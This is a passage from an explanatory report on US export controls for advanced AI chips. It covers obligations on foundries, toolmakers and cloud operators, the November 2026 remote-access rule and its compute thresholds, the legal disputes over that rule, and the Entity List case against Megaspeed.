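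How much China loses is uncertain. A source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify how those chips were made. They may or may not have been lawful products below the limits.

TSMC may also have held shipments for non-Chinese designers while it checks their compliance, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Tom's Hardware. A source in the report expected delays for start-ups in many Asian countries. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cautions that TSMC had not confirmed this pause and that the number and length of the delays were unknown. TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable. The presumption about 16 nm and 14 nm chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new.

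BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it. Until then, a foundry has little reason to accept an order from a customer it has doubts about, because it would be risking its own access to US technology for one order.

### What toolmakers must check

A toolmaker must first check whether US rules cover its machine, either because of the American parts inside it or under the equipment versions of the FDPR. It must then find out what the customer's factory makes as well as who the customer is, because in January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls on certain foreign-made equipment to factories that produce advanced logic or memory chips, even if the owner is not on the Entity List under footnote 5. These controls apply when the supplier has "knowledge" of the destination.

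Whether a factory counts as advanced can depend on very small measurements. For DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers also build HBM, BIS had used a limit of "18 nm half-pitch" since 2022. In December 2024 it replaced this label with figures from an industry roadmap, then discovered that the roadmap described a theoretical chip and that real production differed. A month later it corrected them:

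| Feature of an advanced DRAM chip | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a memory cell | Below 0.0019 square micrometres | Below 0.0026 square micrometres |
| Memory density | Above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre | Above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre |
| Vertical connections through the die | – | More than 3,000 |

A memory cell of 0.0022 square micrometres was too large for the December limit but falls within the January one. BIS acknowledged that the January correction brought more DRAM factories under its controls. A toolmaker's customer could therefore become restricted within weeks without changing its products. The same definition governs how US persons may help such a factory, so a foreign toolmaker also has to consider which of its engineers are US persons.

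A toolmaker's obligations continue after it delivers a machine. The January 2025 rule added controls on parts, software and technical knowledge that let lithography machines using deep-ultraviolet light print smaller features or align the layers of a chip more precisely. It also covers knowledge for certain operations on immersion machines, which print through a film of water for finer detail.

These additions make it harder to separate maintenance from improvement. Replacing a worn part restores a machine to its original performance, while a better part can make it suitable for more advanced chips. A service engineer might do both in one visit, so the toolmaker has to check what each part or software update does. It must also check the factory, since even an ordinary spare part may need a licence if the customer is on the Entity List.

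Licence requirements can also depend on where the seller is headquartered. For deliveries to certain listed chipmakers, BIS had required companies headquartered in restricted countries to get licences for one category of equipment shipped from abroad. In January 2025 it added several more, to match the range that already applied to sellers from other countries without an exemption. Otherwise a Chinese toolmaker's foreign subsidiary could have supplied machines that some of its competitors could not.

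National controls in Japan and the Netherlands simplify part of this work, because the lithography machines they cover are exempt from the zero threshold for American chips. BIS revised its note on this exemption in January 2025 after companies asked which countries had adopted such controls. But the exemption is narrow, and a toolmaker still has to check whether US law applies on other grounds.

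Under the Validated End-User programme, BIS examines a company in advance, and suppliers can then send it specified controlled items without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS removed companies from the programme in December 2024, when it introduced the equipment versions of the FDPR. National Law Review reports that the November 2026 rule kept the general programme but abolished its version for data centres. If a factory lost this approval, routine deliveries of equipment and parts would need new licences. Suppliers therefore have to check the approval again before they ship, even to long-standing customers.

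## How do the controls reach cloud and data-centre operators?

Export law was built around physical goods, such as those that foundries and toolmakers sell. A cloud operator keeps its chips and sells time on them. BIS declared such sales outside the EAR in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a company could run a program on a US server for foreign users without exporting it, as long as the users could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

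After October 2022, these opinions left Chinese companies a way round the chip controls. A company that could not buy an H100 could apparently rent one in another country. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, while demand in China plummeted. It suspects that some of those chips ended up in China, but it also asks why anyone would smuggle chips when renting them seemed to be legal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. (A later section looks at how much they actually rent.)

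### Attempts to close the gap

In 2024 the US government proposed requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* includes rented cloud infrastructure among the subjects of new security measures in that period. This duty would have given officials information about rentals but would not in itself have required a licence for them.

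The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much more ambitious and would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) sets these out. Companies could send chips to a group of allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, without applying. For many other countries BIS would have presumed approval up to a national cap, and for the most sensitive ones it would have presumed denial. Any buyer could also receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Large cloud companies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, provided they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and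 partner countries.

According to Hogan Lovells, recipients of certain shipments under that scheme had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the allied destinations, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service" (renting out computing capacity). The certificate thus treated renting out remote access to a chip as a way of transferring it, which was hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion.

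In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review, it also said it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have curbed the rental of computing power to China. Its guidance that month encouraged exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Operators therefore had advice about suspicious customers but could reasonably think that a commercial rental to a Chinese company was lawful.

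Two measures followed within days of each other in January 2026. One was a BIS rule that allowed case-by-case review of licences to send H200-class chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. An independent laboratory must also examine each shipment before it leaves the United States, and the sales must not reduce foundry capacity for US customers. These conditions apply only to companies that want such a licence. They also make buyers in China responsible for policing their own users, and US officials have little chance to check whether they do. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the policy to create ambiguity and enforcement problems.

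The other measure was the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists the Senate version's sponsors as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale reviewed its status. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse.

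The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote-access rule on 15 November without waiting for the Senate. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Agencies do not usually announce that other departments wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue this one.

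### When does a rental need a licence?

The core of the rule is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, which on its face requires a licence for hardware based on who will rent its computing power. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a company covered by the headquarters test. The section also covers related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

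The section covers data centres in any foreign country, including close allies, but not those inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, and that the EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A data-centre operator serving a Shanghai developer could therefore need a licence for servers in Osaka but not, under this section, for identical servers in Oregon. The Remote Access Security Act would also address the Oregon case, since the Institute for Security and Technology says the Act aims to bring some foreign use of US-hosted computing under export control.

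The licence requirement can also arise years after a sale. Suppose a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for Japanese customers and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to the Shanghai developer. The new use counts as an in-country transfer, so the operator must get a licence first. If the operator has since sold the data centre, the duty passes to the new owner. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must therefore warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use will need one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the warning must be in writing.

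No licence exceptions are available, but National Law Review reports that BIS will review licence applications case by case. For most direct sales to companies from restricted countries, BIS still presumes that it will refuse. So BIS could in principle let a Chinese company rent chips that it would not let the company buy. This makes some sense because an operator can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can recover a chip from its owner.

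BIS can also notify a company individually that specified items need a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that they will be put to a restricted data-centre use. After that, the company can no longer claim ignorance.

### What must a supplier find out?

A chip seller usually knows which data centre is buying its chips but may not know the data centre's customers. Under a note to § 744.24, a seller that wants to show it had no knowledge of a restricted use must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. These checks must cover whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a restricted use and can rebut this only by resolving the doubt before it ships.

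This arrangement lets US officials obtain information from operators with which they have no direct relationship. A data centre that refuses to discuss its tenants may be unable to buy chips. The seller also has a commercial reason to ask more than the rule requires, because it risks a penalty if its customer's answers prove inadequate.

The demand for information is likely to spread beyond chip sales. Katten advises operators to ban restricted use and resale in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit tenants, suspend them and terminate their contracts. It advises lenders to check export-control compliance before financing a data centre, and to treat breaches as a possible ground for default. A tenant that wants to remain anonymous would then have to satisfy its landlord, the landlord's bank and the chip supplier.

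But the answers are only as reliable as what the tenant says about itself. A data centre can record a company's name correctly without discovering who controls the company through a chain of shareholders. And some operators that refuse to answer will have nothing illegal to hide. They may have promised their customers confidentiality, or they may not want rivals to learn who those customers are. The presumption applies equally to these operators and to one that is protecting a smuggler.

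### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The number of chips behind the threshold depends on their speed:

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

National Law Review puts the TPP of an H100 at 15,832, so the answer is just under 758, and a tenant with 758 chips (about 95 servers with eight chips each) is over the limit. For Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of about 54,000, it is 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222, so 223 chips are enough. The same article makes the calculation for several products:

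| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Four racks of B300s are a small order for a company that trains large models. As chips get faster, the same threshold will cover smaller and smaller installations unless BIS raises it. The threshold is already less than half of the 26.9 million that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer receive each year, although that allowance applied to chips shipped over a year and the new threshold applies to the capacity that tenants can use.

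TPP measures how fast chips can compute, so it doesn't depend on how long a tenant runs them. A company that rents 800 H100s for a day has access to about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. A company that rents 700 for a year has access to 11.1 million, which is under it, although it can do more than 300 times as much computing. If BIS applies the threshold literally, a developer could do a good deal of training below it by renting fewer chips for longer, while an operator could need a licence to meet a brief surge in demand.

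An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a tenant across several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. A tenant with access to 7 million TPP in Osaka and 7 million in Frankfurt has a total of 14 million if the operator runs the sites as one pool, but each site stays below the threshold if the two are genuinely separate. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider whether to separate the computing that serves customers from restricted countries. Real separation would be a lawful way to avoid the threshold, but an outsider would have trouble telling it from separation that exists only on paper.

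The lawyers' summaries also leave some doubt about how to count several tenants. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that "companies within the IFR's [interim final rule's] scope" receive, which suggests that ten unrelated Chinese tenants with 2 million TPP each would put an operator at 20 million. Katten recommends tracking computing "per customer group", which would leave each of the ten well below the threshold. The difference matters a great deal to a cloud company with many small customers, and BIS could settle it after the comment period.

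### Three tenants

Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 10,000 H100s. Japan is not among the five countries to which the new destination licence applies, so only the tenants' identity and use of the chips matter. Three prospective tenants each ask for 1,000 chips, an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million per tenant.

In the simplest case, the customer is a Chinese laboratory headquartered in Shanghai. The operator needs a licence to give the laboratory access, and a supplier that ships new chips to Osaka knowing of the plan needs one too. If the laboratory asked for 500 chips instead, it would have access to 7.9 million TPP. Section 744.24 would then require a licence only if the laboratory's use of linked sites, or perhaps the operator's other Chinese tenants, brought the total above 12 million.

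The laboratory's Singapore subsidiary gets the same treatment because its ultimate parent is in Shanghai. If the laboratory sold 60% of the subsidiary to investors in Singapore and kept the rest, it might no longer be the ultimate parent. But the customer checks must still cover any direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country, and BIS wants to prevent companies from using "corporate restructurings or spinoffs" to avoid the rule. Holland & Knight think the note on customer checks may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the licence requirement itself as covering entities that people or companies in restricted countries own or control. On that reading, the subsidiary might remain covered even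 after the sale.

The last tenant is a Korean company with no Chinese owners that trains a model for a client in Shanghai. The Korean company signs the contract and its engineers use the chips, but the rule still applies because the operator provides the computing "for" the client. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says "for" covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to it.

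Providing models is potentially the broadest of these activities. If the Korean company trained a model for general sale and later sold a copy to one buyer in Shanghai, a literal reading of the rule might cover the original training, even though the Osaka operator could hardly have predicted the sale. The requirement depends on knowledge, which protects an operator that asked sensible questions at the time. It also gives operators a reason to ask tenants where they plan to sell their models.

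### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese online retailers and social media companies use many chips to choose which products or posts to show each user. BIS decided that this work posed less of a threat than training advanced models, so it excluded computing used only for a "commercial recommender system". The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, including who the customer is, how much computing is involved and what checks the exporter has made.

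A single product can combine systems that qualify for the exception with systems that do not. A video service might use one system to select clips and another to write their captions, but the exception excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. If the two share a pool of chips, the operator can no longer say that the tenant uses the computing exclusively for recommendations. To rely on the exception, an operator would therefore have to know what its tenant's programs do, which many cloud providers deliberately avoid looking into.

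Katten also found that the exception has no time limit, even though BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and will then need a licence. Until BIS resolves this contradiction, a cautious operator may apply for a licence anyway.

### The deadline for existing tenants

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing to companies from restricted countries has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The Bureau of Industry and Security says an operator without a licence by then may "face future export restrictions". A separate provision lets shipments already on their way when the rule took effect proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

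This deadline is harder to fit into export law than the rest of the section, because an existing tenant may continue as before, with no new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not said which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS has also not defined "significant" for this purpose, although the term appears to mean the 12 million threshold. The threat of being refused more chips may be enough to make an operator that plans to buy them apply for a licence or drop the tenant, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs has less to lose.

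### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to advanced chips whatever their use. A Malaysian university that orders a few servers for climate research needs a licence even if it has no Chinese partners. BIS will consider national security, but also how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it coordinates enforcement with BIS. A host government can therefore improve its companies' chances by policing reexports. (A later section deals with how these governments have responded.)

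When a buyer is exempt because it has a US headquarters or parent, the supplier must report monthly on the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and the date. The exemption favours US cloud companies, which can expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while their local competitors must apply for one. It also steers chips towards the companies that US officials can reach most easily.

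Having an American parent company does not exempt a data-centre operator from § 744.24. A US cloud company in Malaysia can import servers containing 1,000 H100s without a destination licence, but it still needs a licence to give a Shanghai developer access to them in its data centre.

Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as a destination that needs a licence, except for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities, but other law firms' summaries mention only the five countries. The UAE was already on the list of destinations that needed licences in October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), and Morrison Foerster say that the new rule restores earlier requirements for the country groups on that list. The rule may therefore be restoring an earlier requirement for the UAE, and the exception for preapproved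 entities may be the main change.

BIS can extend the destination licence to other countries, and it has threatened further measures against any that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from those countries, impose new licence requirements or lower their standing in the US export-control system. It may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving US exports. Exporters with no part in the evasion could lose sales in America because a local data centre had served a prohibited tenant, even if their government had never agreed to enforce US law.

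### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS calls the remote-access rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a reasonable description for a new shipment. A server crosses a border, the seller knows how the buyer will use it, and BIS has long made licences depend on the intended use. BIS can argue that it is still regulating the server and that renting it out is just another use.

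BIS's position is weaker once the chips are installed, because it has to argue that a Japanese company "transfers" its own servers in its own building when it gives a different customer a password. The regulations do define a change of end use as a transfer, but BIS wrote that definition itself. A court might accept it for a factory that switches from making washing machines to making missiles and still doubt that Congress meant it to cover cloud customers. The 90-day deadline is even more open to challenge, since it can apply when the use has not changed.

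WilmerHale infers from BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act that BIS had thought it needed a change in the law. But agencies often support legislation to remove doubt about powers they believe they already have, and Latham & Watkins refers only to "what many perceive to be a gap". The Senate's failure to act on the bill proves little, because bills can stall for reasons unrelated to their merits.

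Even if a court found that BIS could not regulate the cloud service itself, the controls on chip shipments might survive. Those controls alone could affect most growing cloud companies, which have to keep buying new chips. Operators with a large stock of chips and established Chinese customers would gain the most from a successful challenge.

### Were past rentals already illegal?

BIS also claims that some rentals needed a licence before the new rule existed. It says its October 2023 control on chips supplied "for an entity" from a restricted country "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments where such an entity is the recipient or end user. This interpretation is the basis for its test of whether the entity remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing.

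This test depends on the tenant's share of the data centre, while § 744.24 depends on the amount of computing, so they can give different answers. The examples assume that the supplier knew who the tenant would be:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented by a Chinese company | New test: over 12 million TPP? | Older control, as BIS reads it: over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes | No |
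| 400 | 300 (4.7 million TPP) | No | Yes |
| 1,200 | 900 (14.2 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |

An operator that reads only the new section could miss a licence requirement for a small data centre that mainly serves one Chinese tenant.

BIS has a respectable argument based on the word "for". If a Singapore company buys 1,000 chips because a Shanghai developer has agreed to rent all of them for their working lives, it is natural to say that the company bought them for the developer, who gets nearly everything an owner would. Without a reading like this, a Chinese company could escape the 2023 control by having a cooperative company buy the chips and rent them to it.

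But few readers seem to have understood the rule that way when BIS issued it. Mondaq's October 2023 summary explained similar wording in the FDPR as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, and did not mention tenants. The Wiley alert says flatly that US export controls did not bar such remote access before the new rule, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that they "arguably" did not. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed all along, given that BIS did not explicitly mention rentals in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would not enforce limits on them.

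The critics have the stronger argument on ordinary commercial rentals. BIS had told companies in writing that the EAR did not cover computing capacity, and a company should not have to guess that the word "for" had changed that. BIS's case is much stronger where a data centre was built or equipped at a Chinese company's request, because the purchase itself was then arguably made on that company's behalf.

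BIS says that companies that broke the older control "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". An operator that openly rented most of its chips to a Chinese tenant in 2024 now has to decide whether to report itself for conduct that its lawyers may have approved. Disclosure would give BIS evidence and may concede a legal point that the operator could have won, but if it stays silent, the customer records that its chip supplier now requests could still reveal the rental. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before disclosing anything. BIS needs operators to be open about their tenants from now on, but its reading of the 2023 rule gives those with the most relevant records a reason to say as little as possible.

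## How are violations found and punished?

To prove a violation, BIS usually needs information that someone else holds. A chip supplier knows what it sold, a data-centre operator knows where the servers are and who uses them, and only the host government can force the operator to admit inspectors. Each may have reasons not to cooperate. In the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, about two years passed between the first inquiry and a public restriction, which BIS imposed without finding that any chips had reached China.

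### From a customer check to a criminal charge

The supplier makes the first check by asking know-your-customer questions. It has the sales records and talks to the customer, but it earns money from the sales it checks and has no power to inspect the customer's books. If it sells through distributors, it may never deal with the final buyer.

Investigations often start with those sales records. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that BIS can review a company's purchases through its supplier before contacting the company. In the Megaspeed case, BIS asked Nvidia about both direct and indirect sales. The law firm therefore expects suppliers to demand more documents about end users from their distributors. Sales records can show how many chips a company bought, and through whom, but not where the chips are now.

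If BIS suspects a customer or destination, it can send the supplier an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that particular items need a licence. But the letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor that doesn't know about the suspicion may go on supplying the same customer.

BIS can also send officers on end-use visits to check whether equipment is at its declared location, if the host government and the company let them in. The officers can confirm that a rack of servers is in the building that day, but they need the operator's records to establish where it was a month earlier or who is using it over the internet.

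A company that obstructs an end-use check gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a reason to act against it. In September 2025, BIS put AR Sales, an Indian company, on the Entity List for diverting or trying to divert US-origin items to Russia. BIS also accused it of "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" that had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

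In a voluntary self-disclosure, a company reports its own violation. This can give BIS contracts, emails and customer records that it might never have found. But a company that set out to break the rules is unlikely to come forward, and one that fears a large penalty may prefer to wait and see whether BIS notices. (The next section deals with when self-reporting pays.)

### Listing a company without proving a violation

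Putting a company on the Entity List requires much less evidence than a prosecution. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS can therefore list a company for what it might do, and it does not have to notify the company or invite comments first.

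The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy departments are members. The Treasury joins "where appropriate". The Bureau of Industry and Security says the committee adds companies by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a company listed by mistake must persuade every department to remove it.

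BIS can penalise a company that did not mean to break the rules. It treated Exyte China's deliveries as violations, although it accepted that the contractor had misunderstood the law. Its penalties can be large, such as the $300 million it imposed on Seagate in 2023. Criminal prosecutors, by contrast, must show that the accused acted wilfully, which is harder when orders passed through several companies that each knew only part of the plan. Suspects in China are also unlikely to appear in a US court.

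The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that 17 people in six separate investigations have been charged under the Trump administration with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. It does not break the charges down by outcome. It also reports that the Commerce Department's monetary penalties rose eighteen-fold over the Biden administration's, but gives neither total. A few big cases could account for the increase, so it is weak evidence that the Commerce Department catches more violations.

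### How Megaspeed came under suspicion

Megaspeed, a little-known spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, quickly became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg finding cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The table gives the main steps in the US case.

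| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS opens an inquiry after monitoring suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
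| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule that adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |
| 25 November 2026 | The rule appears in the Federal Register as document 2026-23999 |

The size of the imports does not show that Megaspeed broke the law. Before November 2026, a Singapore company could generally bring Nvidia's advanced chips into Singapore or Malaysia without a licence. The US government would have to show something more, such as that Megaspeed sent chips on to China, as US officials suspect, or bought them on behalf of a Chinese company. Investigators can test the first possibility by finding the servers, but to test the second they need contracts, payments and records of who used the computing.

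Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, was one of Megaspeed's customers. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* cites a report in The Information that Nvidia introduced Alibaba in 2022 to the businesswoman who later ran Megaspeed. The plan was for Alibaba to rent Nvidia hardware owned by another company. The introduction came before the first US chip controls, and the US government allowed such rentals for years afterwards.

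Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the seven companies that BIS listed, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. According to Hindustan Times, it provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars in capital. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* cites corporate records showing that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged IT equipment and other assets to Apex in June 2024 as security for certain contractual obligations.

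The pledge makes the relationship closer than an ordinary cloud rental, but lenders and large customers often ask for security, and a pledge does not mean that any equipment changed hands. If Speedmatrix had failed to meet its obligations, Apex might have had a claim to the servers. Under the headquarters test, Apex would have needed a US licence to take possession of any advanced chips because its parent is in China. That would give BIS a reason to worry about future diversion even if every server had stayed in Malaysia. But BIS has not published this reasoning, and Hindustan Times reports that the specific findings behind Apex's listing are unclear.

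### What BIS found, and what the companies deny

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule, which bases the listings on a "significant risk" that the seven companies are helping to divert advanced chips or will do so. The rule does not identify any chips that reached an unauthorised user. The administration came under more pressure when the press reported that US intelligence suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working for China, but BIS cited the risk of diversion. China calls the spying claims groundless.

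Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it claimed that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. None of the three has publicly confirmed this. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix and had received no evidence that the firm had broken Malaysian law. His statement does little to establish whether anyone broke US law.

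The claim about the inspections could be accurate without clearing the company. An inspector who counts the expected servers at one site in June learns nothing about equipment at other sites or chips that arrive in September. The US government has not published what its agents saw, so outsiders cannot tell whether they found a problem, found none, or could not get the records they needed.

Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted chips subject to US export restrictions, and plans to pursue "all legal avenues". MSFusion, a Malaysian company on the same list, had already denied any equity links with Megaspeed, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but The Straits Times describes it as a Megaspeed subsidiary. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia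 scandal* (2026) reports that a Commerce official claimed only that all six companies had "some link" to Megaspeed. Such a link could be a shareholding or just a contract.

An analyst quoted by Global Times objects that the United States is restricting companies for presumed risks, and that a company could suffer just for belonging to a particular business network. The objection has some merit, because a company cannot easily disprove a risk without knowing the evidence. BIS would answer that by the time it can prove diversion, the chips are in China and nobody can recover them. This argument is strongest when BIS acts early, but here it waited 17 months after its agents visited the company.

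### Why did the listing take so long?

In November 2026, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room about the delay in acting. According to the account relayed by IBTimes UK, Lutnick replied that he did not know why Megaspeed was not on the list and would look into it. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that any such conversation took place.

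Bessent then complained on television that the Treasury, the Department of War, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

This is hard to reconcile with a committee that adds companies by majority vote. The Trade Representative has no seat on it. If the Treasury took part, the Treasury, State and War departments would have three of the five votes, enough for a listing. Without the Treasury, State and War would have two of four, which is not a majority. Either the Treasury's view did not count or the committee never voted. Bessent's remark suggests that Commerce, which chairs the committee and issues the rules, could hold the matter back whatever the other members thought.

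Trade policy is one of several explanations in the reports for why it might have done so. IBTimes UK relays claims by unnamed officials that Lutnick resisted the listing because it could increase tensions with China. Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, also based on Axios reporting, reports that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November 2026. It also reports that Lutnick warned of a trade war and that he and Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler resisted pressure to move forward.

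The record of other listings supports this explanation. The Korea Times reports that the Commerce Department had added no new names to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing. It also cites a Reuters report that the United States had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. In the same period, BIS suspended its affiliates rule as part of a trade truce. A policy of restraint towards China would explain a delay over Megaspeed without any special favour to the company or to Nvidia.

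Another possible reason is Nvidia's influence. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, summarises reports in *The New York Times* and Bloomberg that the Commerce inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. The Taiwanese article presents the joint statement as a rebuttal because the statement describes the Justice Department's role as the normal next stage of the case. But the statement gives no date for any event after June 2025, so it cannot show whether work stopped that August. Democratic lawmakers have opened their own inquiry into Nvidia's influence.

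Megaspeed had known of the investigation since June 2025, when agents inspected its premises and questioned its chief executive. The wish to avoid alerting a suspect, which sometimes leads agencies to delay a public measure, would therefore explain little here.

### What the listing stops

Suppliers now need a licence to provide Megaspeed with any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, notes that listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run. Megaspeed's existing servers will keep working, and the listing itself does not stop Megaspeed from renting them out. Large rentals to Chinese companies fall under the remote-access rule instead.

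Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the listing has essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's processors, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). BIS did not give the seven companies the "Footnote 4" designation, which brings many more foreign-made goods under US control. It has given that designation to Chinese companies in similar circumstances.

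He seems to be wrong about the most powerful chips. As Tom's Hardware replies, the advanced-computing version of the foreign direct product rule already puts those chips under US control wherever they are made. A supplier needs a licence to sell one to Megaspeed, and the listing makes a refusal much more likely. The gap concerns less powerful foreign-made chips. If such a chip falls below the performance limits and has little US content, it may not be subject to the EAR, in which case the listing does not apply to it. McGuire suggests that the omission could be an oversight or a deliberate choice.

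### Nvidia as an enforcer

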